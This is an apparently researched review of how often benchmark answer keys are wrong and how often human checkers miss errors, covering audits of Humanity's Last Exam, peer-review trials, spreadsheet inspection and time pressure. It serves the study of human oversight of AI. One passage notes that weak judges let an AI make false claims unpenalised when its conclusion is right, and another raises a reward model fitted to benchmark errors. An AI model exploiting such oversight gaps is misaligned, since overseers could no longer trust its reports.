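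How much such errors matter depends on the comparison. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 left the ranking of models unchanged. But larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned systematic mistakes in the data. If the share of mislabeled images in ImageNet had been six percentage points higher, a small model would have outscored a larger one on the corrected labels. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, in 2025 and found enough wrong labels to change how language models rank.

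### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-studied case for checking whether questions written by experts contain far fewer errors than older test sets, many of which were labeled by crowd workers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied the questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the organizers' paper, describes the process.

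Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Contributors had to test each question on several leading AI models before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model got it right, which allowed for a lucky guess. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed.

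Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then helped contributors improve the questions, and the organizers and reviewers approved the final set. But the reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require them to verify a contributor's reasoning in full if that would take more than five minutes. For many questions, then, only the contributor, who could win a prize for the question, had worked through the answer. The organizers acknowledged this limitation and, after release, invited the public to report errors.

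#### The dispute over chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, ran its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed answers that looked wrong. It then used human experts and AI to examine the text-only questions in those subjects, and concluded that published research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* described these answers as "incorrect or misleading", which is closer to what FutureHouse measured than the "wrong" in the title.

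Three of its examples show different kinds of fault. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use of ampules, which would make the key wrong.

Another question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it, chemists predict that it is a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. The question itself is flawed, so replacing the answer wouldn't fully fix it.

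The last example asks which of several things adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, have been recorded eating. The answer key gives nectar. FutureHouse searched the literature and found no record of this, while the contributor's explanation mentions several papers that contain one. The failed search is some evidence against the answer but doesn't show that it is wrong.

The organizers responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found an *expert disagreement rate* of about 18%. Some readers have mistaken this for a corrected figure for the whole exam. Biology, medicine and chemistry together also make up about 18% of the exam, so the two numbers are easy to confuse.

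The organizers also recalculated their result with a stricter rule that flagged a question if even one expert dissented, and the rate rose from 18% to 25%. Much of the gap between the two sides therefore seems to come from how they handled dissent, and only a little from how they judged individual answers. Chance and slightly different sets of questions could explain the remaining four points.

Neither rule is clearly better. The organizers describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. They also say that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The snakefly question may be one of these, since three of its options name foods from New Zealand, where no snakefly lives. But a process that lets authors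 defend their questions can also protect wrong answers, particularly when the reviewers know less about the topic than the author.

#### The rest of the exam

The organizers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The organizers, students and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organizers then removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on another 200 questions to reach their final estimate.

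The 15.4% therefore describes the exam after one round of repairs. If it rests on the second sample alone, the margin of error is about five percentage points, too wide to tell whether chemistry and biology are really worse than the other subjects. The "experts" also ranged from students solving questions in this audit to specialists in the later review.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Their procedure doesn't support the conclusion that the 73% they revised or left undecided are all defective.

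Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and the contributor's explanation. Several AI models then tried the question eight times each, and the company's own experts made the final decision. They accepted a question unchanged only if they found no problem in the question or the answer and no serious risk of ambiguity, and they held back any question they were unsure about.

Two teams of experts independently proposed changes to the questions that needed repair, and the company's experts chose between the proposals or combined them. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where corrections can be checked objectively. In other fields they tended to leave doubtful questions undecided. The 689 undecided questions therefore include sound ones that the team lacked the expertise or evidence to confirm.

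The "revised" label also covers many kinds of fault. The team lists 19 categories, with five for the question, ten for the explanation and four for the answer. Only one category is for plainly incorrect answers. The others include missing assumptions, incomplete answers and faulty mathematical notation, some of which would hardly affect how a grader marks a response.

The change in models' scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer had been faulty. If both comparisons drew on the same set of questions, and scores on the other questions did not change, about 18% to 33% of the questions were faulty. This estimate is rough and probably too high. Models helped to check and repair the questions, so some revised answers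 may have moved towards the answers models tend to give.

| Audit | Questions covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence directly conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Organizers' science review | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Disagreement after several reviewers and a reply from the author | About 18% |
| Same review, stricter rule | Same subset | One dissenting expert | 25% |
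| Organizers' general audit | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Disagreement estimated after repairs | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Team revised the question, answer or explanation | 46%, with another 28% undecided |

The first four figures measure how often somebody had grounds to dispute an answer, and the last measures how often a cautious team saw something to improve, so none of them is a count of wrong keys. It is reasonable to plan as if at least one answer in ten on such an exam is unsafe to use as a reference without further checking, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

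### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

The rule that AI models must fail a question before it is accepted makes the exam harder, but it also concentrates errors. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter, because even a correct answer won't match the key, while a sound question is rejected if the models can solve it.

Based on the organizers' numbers, the effect could be strong. Northcutt and colleagues found an average error rate of about 3% in ordinary test sets. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts also had a wrong key, and no model gave the same wrong answer, all 2,100 faulty questions would pass. They would then make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed, more than five times their original share. If models matched the wrong key on a fifth of the faulty questions, the share would still be 13%.

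In practice, some of the 70,000 attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, and later review removed some bad questions. Revision may also have added errors, because a contributor who keeps altering a question until every model fails may eventually succeed by introducing a mistake. FutureHouse also thought the incentives had encouraged trick questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

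Auditors looking for wrong labels start with the items where good models disagree with the key. A benchmark that admits only such items therefore contains only the items most in need of checking. The "hard" image benchmarks in Guo's audit had the same problem.

Errors in the answer key also affect scores more as models improve. Suppose 15% of an exam's keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If the model knows the answer to 10% of the questions, fewer than 2% of the responses marked wrong are right. If it knows the answer to 90%, it scores only 76.5%, and 57% of the responses marked wrong are right, so anyone studying those responses to learn about the model's weaknesses would mostly be looking at errors in the key.

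A developer can reduce the problem by having a second expert solve each question without seeing the key. This takes much more work than a five-minute review, but the extra work is most valuable on the questions that models fail.

### Where the errors come from, and how they spread

With enough models, auditors can do better than counting disagreements. Land and Bikel borrowed a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, which relates each person's ability to the chance of answering a particular question correctly. They used 114 AI models in place of students and seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. For each item, they fitted this curve:

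chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × S(a × (ability − b))

Here S is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing, is c, and the chance that an extremely strong model does is d.

The strongest models answer a hard but sound item correctly, so its d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match it, and d is close to 0. Land and Bikel fitted each item both ways and flagged it if the version with d close to 0 explained the models' answers better.

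They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could analyze this way. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or had no objectively best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabeled, not counting those with no objectively best answer.

Even so, the method misses a large share of the bad items. The flagged group contains about 710, but 3% of the much larger unflagged group is also bad, which adds roughly 550 more. Together, these would make about 6.6% of all items bad, compared with 3.7% when counting only the confirmed flags.

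These figures depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that combined the opinions of several strong models to decide which items were mislabeled. If strong models share a misconception, they may all reject a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may then confirm their mistake. Land and Bikel's method can also miss wrong keys that every model agrees with, because it left out most items on which all the models gave the same answer. It is therefore better for deciding what people should check first than for establishing an error rate.

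They also examined flagged items by hand and found three recurring causes. The most common was labeling by a mechanical rule. In one benchmark, the builders planted a flaw in one of two responses and automatically labeled the other as better. But they had also forced some of the "better" responses to be very brief, so the detailed response with a small flaw could be more useful. In another benchmark, the supposedly better answer about business etiquette in Japan said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

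Other items had no single best answer. Two options might be identical, or the right choice might depend on a convention that the question didn't specify. In one item, the two responses differed mainly in layout, with one written as a short paragraph and the other as a numbered list. Land and Bikel note that such items may be usable in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but are poor test questions because scoring assumes each question has a settled answer.

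The remaining errors were copied from older benchmarks. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reappeared in newer benchmarks that reused their questions. Some builders generated many variants of one item, which multiplied the original mistake. Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies. Two benchmarks with a common source can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

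Errors can also pass from benchmarks into AI systems. Land and Bikel's panel included six *reward models*, which score other models' responses, often to help train those models. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It also ranked highly on one of the affected benchmarks. Its training data may have included the test items by accident, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. It isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone, but in either case part of the model's high score would come from reproducing the benchmark's errors.

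## How often do people miss errors in finished work?

Someone who checks finished work alone usually misses between a fifth and three quarters of the errors in it. Proofreaders miss about 19% of simple spelling mistakes, spreadsheet inspectors miss about 40% of errors, and reviewers for a leading medical journal missed about 70% of the major flaws that researchers had planted in a paper. These miss rates are roughly ten times the error rates of 1% to 5% that Panko gives for simple actions.

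Part of that contrast arises because the rates have different denominators. Suppose 4 of the 100 cells in a spreadsheet are wrong, and an inspector misses 40% of wrong cells but never flags a correct one. The inspector will misjudge an average of 1.6 cells in 100, fewer than the 4 the author got wrong. But that rate includes the 96 cells that needed no correction. The purpose of the inspection is to find the four errors, and if the inspector has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all four is only 13%.

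Errors in finished work are probably harder to see than errors in general, because authors correct many of the obvious ones as they go.

### Proofreading, spreadsheets and code

In the proofreading studies that Panko has collected, people caught 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. The detection rate drops sharply for long words and difficult texts.

People are also more likely to miss a spelling error that forms another word. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that people notice 85% to 95% of errors such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of errors such as "love" for "live". A reader can tell that "ther" is wrong from the word alone, but has to follow the meaning of the sentence to notice that "love" is wrong. Detection rates for grammatical errors are far lower still.

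Spreadsheet inspectors have to understand almost everything they check. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, they found 60% of the errors on average. Experimenters had planted the errors in most of this research, and people may do better or worse on real ones.

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, tested how well people find natural errors, which are made by accident rather than planted. Business students had built spreadsheets from a written description of a company. The researchers took 44 of these spreadsheets, which contained 97 errors in total, and gave each one to another student to inspect. The inspectors didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which is close to the rate for planted errors. The paper doesn't report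 a false-alarm rate. The result may not hold for professionals, because students both built and inspected the spreadsheets.

Panko's papers give different detection rates for people who inspect computer code by themselves. *Thinking is Bad* gives 40% to 60%, and Aurigemma and Panko repeat that range two years later. Panko's 2016 review gives 20% to 40%.

The drop can't come from new evidence, because the seven studies that the 2016 review cites for its range all appeared between 1978 and 1997. The papers with the higher range cite Panko's earlier reviews instead, so the change probably reflects which old studies he counted or how he read them. He doesn't explain it. Two of the seven studies, by Porter, Votta and colleagues, had people inspect written software requirements rather than code, which may have affected the range. Until someone reanalyzes the original experiments, 20% to 60% is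 a fair range for one person working alone. Software companies usually inspect code in teams because one person misses so many errors.

### Which errors escape

Some errors are found much more often than others, which an average detection rate doesn't show. The clearest data come from a 2004 master's thesis by Warren Anderson, who asked 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience to inspect the same spreadsheet. It contained 14 planted errors according to Panko's review, or 15 according to the results that Aurigemma and Panko reproduce. Inspectors found 37% of them on average, and nobody found them all.

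| Planted error | Inspectors who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
| Formula performs its operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| "25" typed instead of the cell reference "C25" | 55% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds where it should multiply | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in a function that counts cells | 8% |
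| Error in a function that looks up values | 6% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% |

About four in ten inspectors missed even the easiest error. Fewer than one in ten found each of the last three, which all require some knowledge of how a particular function or date format behaves. Without that knowledge, an inspector can look at the right cell and see nothing wrong. The typing error in the data is hard to find because the wrong number looks plausible, so the inspector has to compare it with the source.

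Anderson's inspectors found the omitted variable more often than any other error (top row), which is surprising because Panko describes omissions as especially hard to detect. *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for faults in the overall model, including omissions.

The likely explanation is that these are different kinds of omission. A formula that lacks a variable is still on the screen, and an inspector who knows what it should calculate can notice the gap. If the author forgot an entire category of costs, there may be no cell to inspect, so the inspector has to think of those costs unprompted. Panko's review notes that omissions are particularly hard to find when they result from misunderstanding the situation. An inspector who works from the same description may misunderstand it in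 the same way.

Panko's figure of zero is too pessimistic for faulty planning in general, though. Aurigemma and Panko separated *planning errors*, where the author had the wrong idea, from *execution errors*, where the author had the right idea but entered it wrongly. Inspectors found 39 of 81 planning errors (48%) and 11 of 16 execution errors (69%). The two groups include all 97 errors but only 50 of the 54 detections. Even with that discrepancy, inspectors evidently found about half of the planning errors, which made up most of the total.

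The researchers also tested whether two automatic error checkers would flag the same mistakes. Five students who already knew where the errors were ran both programs and judged that the programs had usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. A rule-based program can detect very little when someone has entered a wrong idea neatly.

Spotting a mistake may not be enough to get it fixed. Panko calls a logic error a *Eureka error* if it is easy to prove once found, and a *Cassandra error* if it is hard to prove. A formula that adds a cell twice is a Eureka error. An unrealistic assumption about next year's sales could be a Cassandra error, because the author can defend it and a third person may not be able to tell who is right.

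### Journal reviewers and planted flaws

Reviewers of scientific papers routinely deal with Cassandra errors. Because these reviewers are specialists, their results show how well checkers do when they know the field.

In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses (25%). Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and there was no sign that it did better or worse than the others.

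Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a later, larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They enrolled 607 reviewers and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

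These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. A review only has to advise the editor, so someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But the trial gives evidence against this, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had found no fatal flaw to stop at and still reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

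Another possible objection is that some planted flaws aren't flaws. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in machine learning. The researchers used AI models to insert one flaw into each of many experiment proposals, then asked people with graduate training in the field to judge 210 of the results. The judges compared the original with the altered version, then read what the flaw was supposed to be. They decided that 44 of the 210 alterations were ambiguous or not flaws. In most of those cases, they agreed that the method had changed but not that the experiment had become clearly worse.

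The sample contained a disproportionate number of difficult cases, and the researchers estimate that about 14% of the whole collection is invalid. If 14% of the major errors in the *BMJ* trial were also invalid, and reviewers had rightly ignored them, the detection rate for the first paper would rise from 29% to 33%, so invalid errors would explain only a small part of the misses.

Reviewers do about as badly with flaws that nobody planted. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, compared reviews with a pooled list of flaws. Human reviews mentioned 31% of the critical flaws and 25% of the minor ones. Flaws missing from the list weren't counted, so reviewers may have caught an even smaller share of the total.

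Reviewers also miss omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomized trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, such as missing details of the method. Published checklists specify what a trial report should contain, so a reviewer could replace the open question of what is missing with a series of small judgment tasks, one for each item, and find many of these gaps.

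### Finding the flaw in a long solution

A person who oversees an AI system may have to decide whether a long argument is sound. They can get this right by luck or for a bad reason, so a good test should also ask what the mistake is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for such tests, covering medicine, mathematics and science, law, programming, and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each dataset contains sound and flawed reasoning, with information from experts about the flaws.

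The flaws come from several sources. In one medical dataset, they are natural mistakes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, made when explaining its answers to exam questions. The researchers mostly chose questions it had answered incorrectly. For a set of graduate-level science questions, a model drafted flawed solutions, and experts revised many of them with instructions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a nonspecialist with internet access. For the programming dataset, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs. The researchers ran the programs to confirm that they failed, then kept only the bugs that GPT-4 had missed when it checked the code.

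The collection mainly serves to test AI models and oversight methods, but Recchia and colleagues also measured human experts on part of it:

| Material and checker | Flawed items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Flaw correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions, one clinician | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments, one lawyer | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban, one expert | 87% | 1% | 87% |
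| Sentences in arguments about surgery, majority of three clinicians | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Arguments about whether a program works, programmers | 92% | 7% | 60% |
| Short programs, programmers | 98% | 1% | Not measured |

The last column gives the share of flawed items for which the checker's explanation matched the reference explanation. An AI model decided whether they matched.

The 98% for short programs is far above Panko's range for code inspectors, but the tasks were different. The programmers gave a single verdict on a short program with a clear specification, and if they said it was wrong, they had to supply an input that makes it fail. A code inspector has to find every defect in a larger piece of code. The comparison suggests that people can check work very reliably when the question is narrow and they can prove the answer.

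The figures for law and surgery are high partly because the researchers left out sentences on which the specialist annotators had disagreed, about a fifth of the sentences in each field. A real checker would have to judge these doubtful sentences too, and would probably do worse on them.

On the medical exam questions, the clinician missed 56% of the flawed answers. Lack of time probably wasn't the cause, since the clinicians who annotated this dataset could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Lack of knowledge is more plausible. When the clinicians answered the questions themselves, each agreed with the answer key on only 51% to 59% of them. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences between medical practice in the UK, where most of them worked, and in the US, where the exam comes from. Either way, clinicians are less likely to catch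 a wrong answer that they would have chosen themselves.

The hardest test used 314 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but gave faulty reasons. The programmers' description of the fault matched the reference in 26% of cases. Some may have described a different but real fault, so the true detection rate could be higher. Recchia and colleagues also reviewed common failures by hand and found that people and AI models often missed subtle errors in an argument whose conclusion was correct. This is a weakness for any oversight method that relies on a judge to penalize bad arguments, because an AI system could make false claims without penalty when it was defending the right answer.

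### When errors are rare

Nearly all of these tests contained far more errors than ordinary work does. Anderson put about 15 errors in one spreadsheet, each paper in the *BMJ* trial had 14, and half of the short programs in *FindTheFlaws* had a bug. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a simulated airport baggage screening task. Participants searched a long series of images and reported whether each contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the higher rate, a screener checking 1,000 bags with ten dangerous objects among them would miss three.

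Later experiments found the same pattern in searches for simple shapes, driving hazards and skin lesions. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so their false alarms fall along with their detections. Dismissing a doubtful shape is sensible when targets hardly ever appear, but it is dangerous if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

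Inattention also plays a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a special session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. The difficulty of the cases can't explain the gap, though people may also try harder in a special session than in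 ordinary work.

Some misses are slips that happen because people start pressing the "no" key automatically when nearly every answer is "no". *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes an experiment in which the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, disappeared once participants could correct their last answer. Later studies of difficult searches, however, found that the chance to correct an answer made very little difference.

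Other remedies have had limited success. Wolfe's group tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more rare targets. It consisted of short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

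A related method is to plant known targets throughout the work and tell people when they miss one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this reduced people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, but the benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of targets. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than having a second person read each image.

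These experiments all involve searching images, and reading code or an argument may be different. Anthropic's testers, 13.6% of whom refused a dangerous command, had seen mostly harmless requests before it, and the low-prevalence effect occurs under such conditions. But every tester saw the command in similar circumstances, so the study can't separate the effect of rarity from habit, haste or trust in the program.

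If the effect does extend to such work, planting errors to measure a checker will also change how the checker behaves. Planted errors make errors more common, and feedback makes people more willing to flag the kinds of error they have been shown. The measured detection rate will then overstate how often the checker catches natural errors of other kinds. Keeping planted errors rare avoids much of this problem but makes the measurement slow. At a rate of 1 in 100, a checker has to review 5,000 items to see 50 planted errors, and if the checker catches 35 of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate is still about 56% to 81%.

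## How does the error rate change with time?

People who had 45 seconds to find an answer in a long text got about half the questions wrong, compared with about 9% for people who read the whole text first. People who watch for rare events also usually notice fewer of them after ten or twenty minutes on the task than at the start. This decline is well established for simple detection tasks, but the few measurements from labeling work range from no change to a steep fall in agreement.

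### Less time for each item

In most mental tasks, people can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. A hurried person might make more mistakes by guessing instead of reasoning, or by going through the usual steps less carefully.

*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) reports an experiment designed to tell these apart. Participants saw a machine with five colored lights connected in a chain. Some neighboring lights were always in the same state, and others were always in opposite states. Participants learned these links by predicting one light from its neighbor and finding out whether they were right, until they got at least 15 of 16 predictions right twice in a row. They then answered 40 questions covering every pair of lights, including pairs they had never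 seen together. 81 participants had five seconds per question, with a visible countdown, and the other 81 had no time limit. Each light was equally likely to be on or off, so somebody who didn't reason through the links could only guess.

The time limit lowered accuracy at every distance, even on neighboring lights, which people had just practiced. The researchers had expected people with the limit to do nearly as well as the others on neighboring lights and to fall to chance on distant ones. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 7.8 times as high without the limit (95% interval 4.5 to 14.5). For lights at least two links apart, they were 4.4 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 4.4 would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 87%.

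The time limit lowered accuracy even though most people didn't need more time than it allowed. The median answer took 3.5 seconds without a limit and 2.5 seconds with one, apparently because many participants rushed to avoid running out of time. Some of the drop may also come from people who did run out of time, since unanswered questions counted as wrong.

Prystawski and Goodman explain the pattern with a simple model in which every step has the same chance *p* of a slip. Each slip turns "on" into "off" or the reverse, so a second slip undoes the first, and the final answer is right whenever the number of slips is even. To get the probability of this, score a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Each step multiplies the average score by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. After *n* steps the average score is (1 − 2p)^n, which is also the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. Therefore

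P(correct) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

People who slip on 5% of steps would get a four-step chain right 83% of the time, and people who slip on 10% would get it right 70% of the time. A time limit that doubles the error rate per step from 5% to 10% would therefore raise the error rate of the whole answer from 17% to 30%. These figures include cases where two slips cancel out, but this helps only a little, since the chance of making no slips at all is 81% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. It would help even less in a long calculation, where two mistakes rarely produce the right number.

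The experiment doesn't prove that people reason this way. The researchers point out that people might instead reason carefully and stop when time runs out. They did show that less thorough processing can produce the model's pattern. When they trained small language models on the same links and took answers from earlier layers, accuracy also fell steadily with distance.

Unlike many real questions, the lights also have no tempting wrong answer. Prystawski and Goodman cite earlier experiments in which people judged whether an argument was logically valid. Under time pressure, the participants relied more on whether the conclusion sounded believable. Such errors are systematic, since many hurried judges will make the same one.

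### Reading against the clock

Much of AI oversight involves reading, where a time limit can have a far larger effect. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. One set of annotators read the question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 to choose. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Annotators who read the whole text without a time limit matched the reference answer 91.2% of the time.

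Two features of the project widen this gap. The question writers earned a bonus for questions that most hurried readers got wrong and most unhurried readers got right, so the questions are unusually hard to answer by skimming. The unhurried readers' own answers also counted toward the majority vote that set the reference answer, which raises their score. A separate check avoided this second problem by giving each of 367 questions to three new readers. Their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time, but a majority of three usually does better than one person.

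The hurried readers improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. An error rate measured on newcomers to a timed task may therefore overstate how often experienced people make mistakes.

The unhurried readers spent only about 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions, or around three minutes per question, including some extra questions about its quality. The hurried readers got a new text for each question. If an oversight scheme has many small questions about the same document, having one person read it properly and answer all of them may take less time than it seems, but a single misunderstanding could then affect many answers.

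### Where extra time stops helping

People need very little time to recognize a familiar object. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, a 2024 experiment on image labeling, workers who saw each picture for one second were about as accurate as people in an earlier project with no time limit. The paper also found that accuracy fell with shorter limits.

*Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016) tested an even faster task, in which 1,000 workers watched streams of dot patterns and reacted when a particular color appeared. The miss rate stayed below 30% only when the targets were at least 400 milliseconds apart, which is about the minimum time people need to react to a signal.

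With long texts, a little more time may not improve accuracy. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from an early version of *QuALITY*, with two possible answers instead of four. In a pilot, judges had 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Accuracy was virtually the same at all three limits, and if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the text, and less when they also had passages and arguments picked out for them.

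In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, judges typically answered after about a minute. Their accuracy was only around 70%, well below what careful readers achieve on such questions, yet judges who took longer on average were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that none of these limits gave the judges enough time to read the text. Most of the stories were about 5,000 words long, which takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. An extra 30 or 60 seconds allows a little more searching, and once the obvious searches have failed, people answer from what they have found. Parrish and colleagues accept that 120 seconds may still have been too short. The limits also changed between rounds of the pilot, so practice and differences between the questions could have hidden a small benefit from extra time.

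Accuracy therefore probably rises in steps. It improves until people have taken in the material they can reach, then stays flat unless they have enough time to do something different, such as read the whole document or work through a proof. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had five minutes to spend on a contributor's reasoning, which would often leave them on the flat stretch. Even unlimited time doesn't make up for missing knowledge, which probably explains why the clinician in *FindTheFlaws* missed so many flawed answers.

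How long someone takes is a poor guide to whether more time would help, because people also slow down when a question is hard or when something distracts them. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) compared time and accuracy when workers judged whether a web link matched a name. Slower workers did better on some items, worse on some, and the same on others. Accuracy was lowest among the very fastest answers, which may have been careless, and the very slowest.

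### Time already spent on the task

In laboratory experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) review more than 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covers 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. It measures *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from everything else, which takes both detections and false alarms into account. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations between the start and end of a session, where the standard deviation reflects the variation in scores that time on the task doesn't explain. That is a substantial decline, but it can't be converted directly into a number of missed errors.

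In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each, about one per second, and had to press a key for each zero. One in six characters was a zero, and the rest were normal or backward Ds. According to the fitted trends, the detection rate for students who received no feedback fell by about 13 percentage points over nine minutes in one experiment and by about 23 points over 18 minutes in another.

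Performance may decline less on tasks that require people to interpret symbols. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues includes two fairly comparable groups of 30 conditions each. In both groups, items appeared in quick succession and people could judge each one without remembering an earlier one. The average decline was 0.74 when the target differed physically, such as in brightness, and 0.47 when people had to recognize a digit or letter. Only nine other conditions used symbols, so there is little evidence about slower tasks of this kind.

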